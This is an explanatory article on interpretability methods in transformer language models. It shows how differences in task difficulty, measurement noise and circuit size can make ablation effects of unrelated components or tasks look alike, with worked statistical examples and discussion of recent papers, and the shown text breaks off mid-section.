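# Removing task difficulty from comparisons of model components

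## What is compared when components are tested across tasks

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output by studying the parts inside it. In one common experiment, researchers disable a single part, run the network again and record how much worse it does. Repeating this over many tasks gives a list of numbers for each part. Two lists may rise and fall together because the parts do similar work, or because the tasks differ in difficulty. When a part is disabled, a model's score can fall further on a task it almost always gets right than on one where it barely beats guessing. Removing task difficulty means estimating how much of each number follows from the difficulty of the task, and then comparing what remains. Few people have tried this directly on the parts of language models, so much of the evidence comes from related work such as benchmark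 statistics and brain imaging.

### Components, and what it takes to disable one

The networks in these experiments are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP block both read from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their output to it.

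A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron inside an MLP block. The number of components to test depends heavily on the choice of unit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components when counting heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when counting neurons. A circuit is a set of components, with or without the connections between them, that researchers have identified as responsible for some behaviour.

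Disabling a component is called ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no "off" value for a head, so the experimenter has to replace the head's output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a sample of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another prompt. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) favours resampling, arguing that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it could really be in. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage.

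The choice of replacement values can change a result substantially. In one test, *Through the Looking Glass* kept a circuit and replaced everything outside it. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better than it is because they also remove the components that were pushing against the prediction.

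Activation patching is a closely related method. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies a component's output from one run into the other. For example, in the first prompt Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to someone, so the next word should be "Matthew". In the second prompt Matthew gives the ring, so the next word should be "Robert". If copying one head's output from the second run into the first shifts the model's prediction towards "Robert", that head carries information about who gave the ring.

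With either method, the quantity of interest is a difference:

effect of component c on task t = performance on t with the network intact − performance on t with c altered

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use this formula with accuracy as the performance measure and zeros as the replacement. If removing a head lowers a model's accuracy on a task from 90% to 74%, the head's effect on that task is 16 points. Effects can also be negative. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a class of "interfering" heads whose removal improves performance. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, instead measured performance by the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can change even when the model's answer doesn't. An effect therefore depends on the component, the task,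 the replacement value and the performance measure. Papers often leave the last two implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes.

Removing a single head often has little effect, because other heads can compensate for it. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, removed a random quarter of the 384 heads in each of 3,000 trials and scored each head by the average loss over the trials that included it. Bair and colleagues also removed random subsets of heads, but estimated each head's contribution by regression. Such scores measure a head's contribution when many others are also missing, which may differ from the effect of removing it alone.

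### One matrix, two readings

The effects form a matrix with a row for each component and a column for each task. Each row is a component's effect fingerprint, and each column is a task profile. Researchers compare rows when they claim that two heads have the same function, and columns when they claim that two tasks use the same components.

Bair and colleagues make claims about rows when they distinguish task-specific heads from universal ones. A task-specific head has a large effect on its own task and little effect on others. Zeroing as few as five of these heads cut performance on the target benchmarks by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. Zeroing a universal head hurts performance on many tasks.

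Work on columns goes back at least to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, the model has to name the recipient in sentences like the one about the ring, and it preferred the right name every time. In Colored Objects, it reads about three objects and has to give the colour of one of them, which it did correctly 49.6% of the time. The researchers traced both circuits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that isolates the route by which one component influences another, and kept the top 2% of heads for each task. The two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

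Equal difficulty can hardly explain that overlap, because the two baselines are so far apart. Heads that every task needs could explain it. Two other tasks help test this explanation. A task about predicting a later year shared 4 of its 18 components with Colored Objects, and a task about naming capital cities shared 4 of 16. When Merullo and colleagues forced four heads from the first task's circuit to behave on Colored Objects as that circuit would predict, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence for a common mechanism than any count of shared heads. The count was also not stable in larger models. Among the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several XL heads still played the same kind of role in both tasks.

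Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, compared whole columns instead of lists of top heads. They trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads, on two related tasks at once, for example addition with numbers of up to 16 digits and subtraction with up to 32. The models could often add numbers longer than any in their addition training, though this varied between training runs. For each task, the researchers mean-ablated one head at a time and recorded the drops in accuracy in a 6×6 grid. They measured how differently two tasks used the heads by taking the average absolute difference between the tasks' grids. During training, the grids mostly became more similar when the gap in accuracy between the two tasks shrank. An unrelated pair (addition, and copying the first number) showed no such relation.

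Cai and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shared mechanisms, and it may be one. But a shrinking gap also means the two tasks are converging in accuracy, and how far accuracy can drop depends on where it starts. The grids might have become more similar partly for that reason. The unrelated pair does not rule this out, because its gap never closed.

The word "fingerprint" has a looser sense in Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, a single-author preprint on Google's Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun took six layers of the model, 192 heads in all, froze them, and trained a thin interface around them for four tasks without any language in them, such as copying strings of bits and adding binary numbers. Zeroing the heads one by one gave an effect for each head on each task. Separately, Bektursun scored every head on how strongly it attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. Five heads ranked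 first or second on at least one of the four tasks, and four of those five were among the top 38 for matching words, a coincidence with a probability of 0.006 if the two rankings were unrelated. (The headline figure, 0.0013, leaves out the fifth head.)

This fingerprint is a match between two rankings, and no one has correlated one head's list of effects with another's. In a simulated robot task, zeroing one of the four heads lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while zeroing a comparison head in the same layer lowered it to 46.7%. The difference shrank to a factor of 1.2 when the comparison head had output weights of similar size, so some of it may come from the size of the weights, which has little to do with matching words. Bektursun claims that the heads matter in both settings but leaves open whether they compute the same thing. Attempts to patch the relevant information from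 one run into another failed.

### Measuring the similarity

Three measures are common, and an invented example shows how they differ. A model performs eight tasks, with a baseline accuracy of 90% on the easy ones (tasks 1 to 4) and 50% on the hard ones (tasks 5 to 8). Removing component A, B or C lowers accuracy by the following number of percentage points.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
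|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of A | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of B | 16 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Effect of C | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The row for A is its fingerprint. The profile of task 1 is the column 16, 16, 12. The average loss is 10 points for all three components, so they differ only in how that loss is spread across the tasks.

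Pearson correlation asks whether two lists are above and below their own averages in the same places. For lists x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Subtracting 10 from every entry gives 6, 6, 2, 2, −2, −2, −6, −6 for A and 6, 2, 6, 2, −2, −6, −2, −6 for B. The products of the pairs add up to 128 and the squares add up to 160 for each list, so r = 128/160 = 0.80. For A and C, the products add up to 32 and the squares to 160 and 32, so r = 32/√(160 × 32) ≈ 0.45. For B and C, r is exactly 0.

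Huang used the same statistic to catch a programming error. Natural-looking code for zeroing a head in GPT-2 small acts after the layer has already mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it removes a slice of the mixture without cleanly disabling any single head. Across the 144 heads, the effects from this code correlated at 0.057 with those from a correct version.

Cosine similarity, Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²), has the same form as correlation but does not subtract the means. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses it to check whether a vector of lesion effects keeps its direction when the damaged weights are set to averages instead of zeros. In the example, the cosine is 0.97 for A and B, 0.93 for A and C, and 0.90 for B and C, which have a correlation of zero. The cosines are all high because every entry in the table is positive, and lists of positive numbers point in broadly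 the same direction whatever their pattern. A high uncentred cosine between two components may therefore mean little more than that both do some damage on every task.

The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. It suits circuits, which are sets of components. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues report seems to be a Jaccard index, since the two tasks share 25 heads, the first task alone uses four and Colored Objects alone uses three, and 25/32 is 0.78. Applying the index to fingerprints requires a cutoff. If a component counts as mattering for a task when its effect is at least 12 points, then A and B both matter for tasks 1 to 4, and their index is 1 because the cutoff discards every difference between their effects. A and C both matter for two of the six tasks for which at least one of them matters,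 so their index is 0.33.

These are all raw similarities, computed on the effects as measured. Linear regression can remove the part of those effects that task difficulty accounts for. It uses a difficulty variable x, a measure of how hard each task is, such as baseline accuracy, and fits the straight line a + bx that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the line and a component's effects across the tasks. The line predicts an effect for each task, and the residual is the measured effect minus the prediction. If the line predicts a drop of 10 points for some task and the component causes a drop of 13, the residual is 3. Adjusted similarity is the similarity between two lists of residuals.

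A is closer to B than to C by every raw measure here. But removing either A or B does more damage on the easy tasks than on the hard ones, while removing C does the same average damage on both. A and B may share this pattern because they do the same job, or because removing almost any component has this effect on these eight tasks. A correlation of 0.80 is consistent with either explanation.

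## How difficulty makes unrelated components look alike

A simple model shows how difficulty alone can produce a correlation like the 0.80 between components A and B. Suppose that the effect of component j on task t is

e(j,t) = a(j) + b(j)·d(t) + s(j,t)

Here a(j) is a constant amount of damage from altering component j, d(t) is the difficulty variable for task t, b(j) is how strongly the component's effects follow that variable, and s(j,t) is the component's specific effect, which reflects its own work on that task. Larger values of d(t) can mean harder or easier tasks, depending on the variable used. If it is baseline accuracy, they mean easier tasks. Statisticians call this a one-factor model because a single quantity that varies from task to task enters every fingerprint. The one-factor model treats difficulty as given, although baseline accuracy depends partly on the components themselves.

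Take two components whose specific effects, s₁ and s₂, are independent of each other and of difficulty. The constants a₁ and a₂ are the same on every task, so they drop out when each list is compared with its own average. The covariance of the two fingerprints is then b₁b₂·Var(d), because every other product averages out to zero. The variance of each fingerprint is b²·Var(d) + Var(s). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

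r = b₁b₂·Var(d) / √{[b₁²·Var(d) + Var(s₁)] · [b₂²·Var(d) + Var(s₂)]}

If b is 1 for both components, difficulty has a variance of 4, and each specific effect has a variance of 1, then r = 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. Components A and B in the invented example have the same 4-to-1 ratio of variances. Difficulty moves each component's effect up or down by 4 points (a variance of 16), the specific effect moves it up or down by 2 (a variance of 4), and the two specific effects are uncorrelated.

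The researcher partly controls r, because Var(d) depends on the choice of tasks. For the same two components, tasks with a difficulty variance of 0.25 would give r = 0.2, and tasks with a variance of 9 would give r = 0.9. A benchmark suite whose tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible will therefore tend to make components look more alike than one whose tasks are similar in difficulty.

The formula does not explain why effects should follow difficulty. Possible reasons include headroom, the shape of the accuracy curve, the fragility of some tasks, and noise in the baseline.

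### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between baseline performance and chance. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so accuracy can fall by 65 points from a baseline of 90% but only by 5 points from a baseline of 30%.

Suppose that removing one component lowers a model's above-chance accuracy by a fifth on every task, and removing another lowers it by three fifths. If chance is 25%, then on tasks with baseline accuracies of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, removing the first component lowers accuracy by 13, 9, 5 and 1 percentage points, and removing the second lowers it by 39, 27, 15 and 3. The second set of effects is three times the first, so their correlation is exactly 1, even though neither component is specialized for any of the tasks.

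The extreme case is a task that the model cannot do at all. Huang gave GPT-2 small 200 additions of numbers up to 20, and it got none of them right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. In a fingerprint based on accuracy, such a task adds a zero for every head whose ablation doesn't raise accuracy. This effect of difficulty follows from the arithmetic, but Huang used only two tasks and did not compare heads' fingerprints across them.

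Headroom can also dominate the results of a real experiment. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied two small models that combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that uses less computation to carry information along the text. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers with linear attention as that mechanism and 6 with ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with ordinary attention and a state-space model (SSM) side by side. The study removed all instances of one mechanism at a time and ran five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths problems), ARC-Challenge (science), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

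| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, intact | 48.9 | 35.0 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen without linear attention | 25.0 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen without ordinary attention | 21.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| Falcon, intact | 56.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Falcon without SSM | 22.4 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
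| Falcon without ordinary attention | 22.8 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 22.7 |

Treat each mechanism as one component and its five drops in accuracy as its fingerprint. The two fingerprints then correlate at about 0.98 in Qwen and 0.96 in Falcon. (Borobia and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from their scores.)

Almost all of this similarity comes from headroom, the gap between the intact model's score and chance. Chance is 25% on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which have four options, and about zero on GSM8K, where the model must write out a number. Nearly every ablation took the model to within a few points of chance on these four benchmarks, so the drop roughly equaled the headroom whichever mechanism was missing. The only clear exception is HellaSwag without ordinary attention. TruthfulQA scores hardly changed. The intact models scored 22% and 29% and the ablated ones between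 23% and 27%, which suggests that the intact models were already close to guessing, although Borobia and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as the most robust benchmark.

Two components with almost identical accuracy fingerprints can have very different effects on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Removing linear attention multiplied Qwen's perplexity by about 35,200, while removing ordinary attention multiplied it by 82. In Falcon, the factors were 53 for the SSM and 3.2 for attention. Unlike accuracy, perplexity can keep getting worse after a model's performance falls to chance.

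This is good evidence of a difficulty effect, but the intervention is crude. Removing a quarter or more of a model's layers makes subtle differences hard to detect. Skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its feed-forward network, so the two Qwen ablations would share some damage even without a difficulty effect.

### The shape of the accuracy curve

Milder damage can cause a similar problem even when accuracy stays well above chance on every task. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly when its score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one, and that removing a component shrinks this margin by the same amount on every question. Only the questions with slim margins change from right to wrong. Slim margins are more common on a task where the model gets half the questions right than on one where it gets 95% right, so accuracy falls more on the harder task.

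The logistic function is a common way to describe this. It turns a task's strength x, in units called logits, into an accuracy:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so that x = ln[p / (1 − p)]

An accuracy of 50% corresponds to x = 0. Losing half a logit lowers the accuracy to 37.8%, a drop of about 12 points. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to x = 2.94, and the same loss lowers it to 92.0%, a drop of 3 points. The same loss lowers an accuracy of 10% by about 4 points.

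Two components that each remove a small, constant number of logits from every task will therefore both seem to matter most for tasks of middling difficulty, and their fingerprints will correlate almost perfectly. The difficulty variable in the one-factor model is then the steepness of the logistic curve, proportional to p(1 − p), rather than accuracy itself. Headroom predicts more damage at 95% accuracy than at 50%, whereas the logistic curve predicts less. Which matters more depends largely on the size of the damage. Small losses follow the steepness of the curve, but a very large loss reduces every task to floor accuracy, so the damage depends only on headroom.

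On Huang's other task, completing a repeated sequence of four words, GPT-2 small was near the ceiling, with 99.5% accuracy. Removing any one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. If this changed few answers, it would fit the logistic account, but Huang does not report accuracy after the ablations.

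Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure solves only part of the problem, since the continuous measure has a baseline too. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 152 million parameters on two-step arithmetic. At each of four points in training, they ran 48 trials, each removing a random 1% of the upcoming training data, and recorded how much the loss on held-out problems changed after 100 steps. (Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct output, so lower is better.) Between the first point and the last, the standard deviation of these changes fell by a factor of 44, while the loss fell by a factor of about 600, from 0.342 to 0.00055. The effect of removing data therefore shrank in absolute terms but grew as a share of the remaining loss, from 0.08% to about 1.1%.

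This experiment is about training data and follows one task through training instead of comparing several, so it applies to components by analogy. If a model has almost no loss on a task, removing a component can have a tiny absolute effect on the loss but a large relative one. The choice of scale can therefore change which tasks the component seems to matter for.

### Fragile tasks

Headroom and the logistic curve both concern how performance is measured, but some tasks are also fragile in themselves, so almost any intervention harms them. A calculation with many steps is a plausible example. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and removing a component lowers this to 95%. Accuracy falls by 4 points on a one-step problem, but from about 90% to 60% on a ten-step problem where every step has to be right. Any component whose removal makes the model slightly less reliable would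 therefore appear to matter more for long calculations than for short ones, whatever its function.

GSM8K seems to be fragile in this way. In Falcon, Borobia and colleagues also removed each mechanism from only the early, middle or late third of the blocks. Without the late SSMs, the model lost 24 of its 40 points on GSM8K but only 3 of its 32 points above chance on MMLU. Without late attention, it lost 14 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MMLU. MMLU stayed far above the floor in both cases, so headroom cannot explain the contrast. Removing attention from the middle third also lowered the GSM8K score more, but removing the middle SSMs lowered both scores by about the same share of their headroom. These tests used 50 GSM8K questions each, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

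The damage in this experiment also depended little on which mechanism was missing, since removing the same number of layers at random from Qwen lowered average accuracy about as much.

Li and Subramani found a similar effect in circuits for six tasks in five models. They compared the damage to each task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage under one method of finding circuits, and 5.4 points more under another. A researcher comparing these circuits by their effects could easily conclude that unrelated tasks use the same mechanism.

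Li and Subramani's explanation is that the circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. For most tasks, removing a circuit also did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, so the damage comes from losing parts that many tasks need, not just from the number of parts lost. With circuits of individual neurons, performance on a task fell much more when its own circuit was removed than when another task's was. Together, these results are evidence of generic damage. They are compatible with a difficulty effect, but the experiment did not test whether the damage follows difficulty.

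Removing Huang's five heads also seems to do general damage. Huang selected them for their effect on copying, but removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 on average, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139, which was not clearly larger than for randomly chosen heads (p = 0.078). In a repeat with 500 examples, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to all later layers. Removing selected heads doesn't always do such general damage, since in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the selected heads did affect copying more specifically.

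Fragility and difficulty are also different. Studies of pruning, which deletes many of a network's weights at once, disagree about how the two are related. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) argues that deleting the smallest weights of a pre-trained model harms performance on difficult tasks in particular. Some of its experiments made a single task harder by giving the model less fine-tuning data. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports that a network trained on a hard task lost accuracy much faster under pruning than one trained on an easy task.

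*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) found the opposite in one of its datasets of requests to a smart-home assistant, where heavy pruning reduced accuracy more on simple and medium requests than on complex ones. If the simple requests started with higher accuracy, they had more room to fall, which may partly explain the result. Either way, a task's baseline accuracy doesn't reliably predict its fragility, and predictions based on it can even be backwards.

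### Noise in a shared baseline

Two fingerprints can correlate even when neither component has any effect, because researchers normally use the same baseline score for every component. Suppose that altering component 1 or component 2 makes no real difference on any task. Their measured effects on task t are then

n₀(t) − n₁(t) and n₀(t) − n₂(t)

where n₀ is the error in the baseline score and n₁ and n₂ are the errors in the other two scores. If the errors are independent and each has variance v, both effects have a variance of 2v. Their covariance is v, because n₀ appears in both. The correlation is therefore v/2v = 0.5.

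If the intact model scores well on a task partly by luck, every component will seem to have helped on that task, and the task will look easier than it is. Measured effects and measured baseline accuracy will then rise together, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of headroom.

Sampling errors can be large. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 2,000 questions.

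Much of the error in a component's measured effect comes from the choice of questions, since some samples are harder than others. Testing the intact and altered models on the same questions removes most of this error, because a hard sample lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them roughly unchanged. If the model answers the same way each time, a component that doesn't influence any answer will have a measured effect of exactly zero, instead of a random number that depends on the baseline.

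Any remaining errors in the baseline can still produce a correlation, but a smaller one. Suppose two components have independent specific effects, each with a variance of 9, and no difficulty effect. If every score has an error variance of 9, the expected correlation is 9/(9 + 18) = 0.33. If using identical questions reduces that error variance to 1, the expected correlation falls to 1/(9 + 2) = 0.09. Identical questions don't fully solve the problem, because the same borderline questions may flip under many different ablations.

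The experiments on thirds of Falcon show how a mismatch can arise. Borobia and colleagues measured the GSM8K baseline on 100 questions but tested each third on 50. If those 50 were harder than average, all six ablations would look more damaging than they were. The researchers advise reading these scores for their direction and general pattern.

### Evidence from steering

Two studies of steering are often relevant to this problem but harder to interpret. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. A steering vector is an intervention rather than a component, but its effects on a set of tasks also form a fingerprint.

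Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested steering on 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms and naming capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the average activation after prompts with worked examples minus the average after prompts without them. In each model, accuracy on a task before steering correlated with accuracy after steering, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the models already have.

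Accuracy after steering includes the accuracy the model started with, so the two would probably correlate even if steering added a random amount to every task. The gain is therefore a better measure of whether difficulty determines the effect of an intervention. In the accuracies that Nadaf reports, the gain correlates with the baseline at only about 0.36 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and about −0.25 for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The negative value could partly reflect a ceiling. Gemma formed plurals correctly 71% of the time before steering and 100% after, so it could not have gained more than 29 points, whereas its accuracy at naming an object's category rose from 14% to 90%. The correlation between accuracy before and after steering is thus compatible with a difficulty effect but does not establish one.

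For *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour of an AI assistant, and derived seven steering vectors per dataset from differently constructed prompts. The vectors for a dataset often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet for many pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effectiveness was correlated at more than 0.8 across the datasets. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative.

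The vectors would agree in this way if some datasets were easy to steer with almost any reasonable vector. But all seven vectors for a dataset target the same behaviour, which may be why they agree. The weaker agreement on individual questions does not show which explanation is right, because a single question is a much noisier measurement than an average over 500. Headroom and the logistic curve are unlikely explanations, since Braun measured the change in the gap between the two answers' logits, which has no floor at chance. Braun suggests that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated. That separation would still be a property of the dataset that affects every vector, but baseline accuracy might not capture it.

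## Comparing tasks by the components they use

Difficulty varies across the entries in a component's fingerprint but is the same for every entry in a task profile, so it affects comparisons between tasks differently from comparisons between components.

Suppose, as in the headroom example, that removing each of three components in turn lowers above-chance accuracy by one fifth, three fifths and two fifths on every task. If chance is 25%, a task with a baseline of 90% has the profile 13, 39, 26, and a task with a baseline of 30% has the profile 1, 3, 2. The two profiles have a Pearson correlation of 1, because multiplying every number in a list by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, leaves a correlation unchanged. A regression on difficulty can't be fitted within a profile, because difficulty takes only one value there.

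Other measures of similarity do respond to such changes. The average absolute difference, which Cai and colleagues used for their grids of heads, is 24 points for these two profiles. All three components pass a cutoff of 10 points on the easy task and none do on the hard one, so the Jaccard index is 0. If a researcher instead selects the two components with the largest effects on each task, the index is 1.

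Even correlation is reliable only if difficulty affects all components alike. If some components' effects depend on difficulty more than others do, difficulty adds a different amount to each entry. A researcher could regress each component's fingerprint on difficulty and then compare the columns of residuals. But this also subtracts each component's average effect, which tends to make the correlations between tasks negative. When difficulty affects all components alike, it can still distort the comparison through noise and circuit size.

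### Noise

Suppose that each measured effect is the true effect plus an independent error. The errors in two profiles add nothing, on average, to their covariance, but they increase the variance of both. Reliability is the share of a profile's variance that is not noise, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of profile 1 × reliability of profile 2)

If the true correlation is 0.9 for every pair of tasks, and reliability is 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.4 for hard ones, the expected values are:

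- two easy tasks: 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.81
- an easy task and a hard one: 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.54
- two hard tasks: 0.9 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36

A researcher who clustered these tasks would find the easy ones grouped tightly and the hard ones scattered, and might conclude that the easy tasks share a mechanism. Dividing each value by the square root in the formula gives 0.9 again, if the reliability estimates are good.

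Hard tasks may be less reliable partly because they have little headroom. If the share of headroom lost when a component is removed has a standard deviation of 0.1 across components, the true effects have a standard deviation of 6.5 points on a task with 65 points of headroom and 0.5 points on a task with 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 point on both tasks, reliability is 0.98 on the first and 0.20 on the second.

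Splitting the data in half is a simple way to measure reliability. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) did this for 67 rules of English grammar in seven models. For each rule, the study selected the 1% of units (single entries in the residual stream at some layer) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The sets from two independent halves of the sentences overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the rule, compared with about 1% for random sets. The study measured differences in activity rather than the effects of ablation, but both measures have the same problem with noise.

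The main finding is that units for one kind of agreement, such as a verb matching its subject in number, overlapped more with units for other kinds of agreement (15% to 23%) than with units for rules unrelated to agreement (6% to 8%). If overlap behaves roughly like a correlation, reliabilities between 63% and 95% could make some pairs look about 1.5 times as similar as others. The observed difference is about two- to fourfold, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

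### Circuit size

Suppose a researcher adds components to a circuit until it reproduces 90% of the model's performance, which takes 20 components for one task and 80 for another. Even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index is only 20/80 = 0.25, because the index can never exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. Any rule that stops adding components at a fixed level of performance can therefore make tasks look different just because one needs more components.

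Circuit size can vary even when the task stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy the next item of a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in all. The extraction method tests connections between components one by one and keeps those whose removal would change the model's output by more than a set threshold.

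Rarer tokens gave larger circuits with different connections. Yet the circuits worked on each other's tokens, and in every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The four larger models copied with at least 92.9% accuracy, so baseline accuracy would hardly have shown any difference in difficulty between the bands. Moving the threshold one step up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of 2 to 3, which by itself caps the Jaccard index at 0.33 to 0.5, but it changed how well circuits transferred between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points.

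Size also affects the circuits of Li and Subramani. Their six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge sets of the ARC science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear on at least half of its lists.

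At the level of neurons, this rule produces very unequal circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, with one of their two methods, the circuit has 200 neurons for ARC-Challenge and 6,767 for the colour task, so the Jaccard index of the two cannot exceed 0.03. A low index here says little about whether the tasks share neurons. On average over the other five tasks, 74 of the 200 ARC-Challenge neurons also belong to the other task's circuit, whereas random selection would give about two. (ARC-Easy is one of the five, so the figure for less related tasks must be lower.)

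Difficulty doesn't obviously determine the sizes of these circuits. The model has similar accuracy on Boolean logic (72%) and ARC-Challenge (69%), but its circuit for Boolean logic has 2,734 neurons. The variety of the examples is a more likely cause, since ARC questions differ in content while the other four tasks follow templates.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the same number of components for every task, which removes the limit that unequal circuit sizes put on the index. But a task that depends on only 20 components then gets another 60 that hardly matter and may be mostly noise. Dividing the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit gives 1 for the nested pair, but it also counts a tiny circuit inside a huge one as a perfect match. Reporting the circuit sizes alongside the index is safest.

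### Components that every task needs

Some components matter for almost everything a model does, and they raise the similarity of all pairs of tasks. Suppose that component j has a general effect g(j), the same on every task, plus a specific effect that is independent from task to task. If the specific effects have the same variance on every task, the correlation between any two profiles is

r = Var(g) / [Var(g) + Var(s)]

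This has the same form as the one-factor formula for fingerprints, with general effects in place of difficulty. The correlation between two tasks would be the same whether their difficulties were equal or very different.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six of Li and Subramani's circuits. The addition circuit shared an average of 26 components with each of the other circuits, so most of this overlap is components common to all six tasks. Fourteen of the 17 are MLP blocks, and the other three are attention heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in indirect object identification.

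In the two Gemma-2 models, a high overlap was almost inevitable. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, and one of the two methods chose almost only these blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.69 whatever the tasks are. Boolean logic and indirect object identification had identical circuits, although the Gemma models score 57% to 64% on the first task and 100% on the second.

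The units in the agreement study might similarly have been responding to anything odd in a sentence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this by replacing nouns or verbs with others that made the sentence strange but still grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. The researchers take this as a sign that the agreement units mainly reflect grammar. But 13% is not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement, so part of the overlap between those kinds may come from a general response to unexpected words.

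Across a set of tasks, general components raise the similarity of every pair by about the same amount, while difficulty raises it more for some pairs than for others.

### Regression on pairs of tasks

Since difficulty varies between pairs of tasks, a researcher can remove it there. Each pair of tasks t and u becomes one observation:

similarity(t,u) = β₀ + β₁·|d(t) − d(u)| + β₂·[d(t) + d(u)]/2 + β₃·same(t,u) + error

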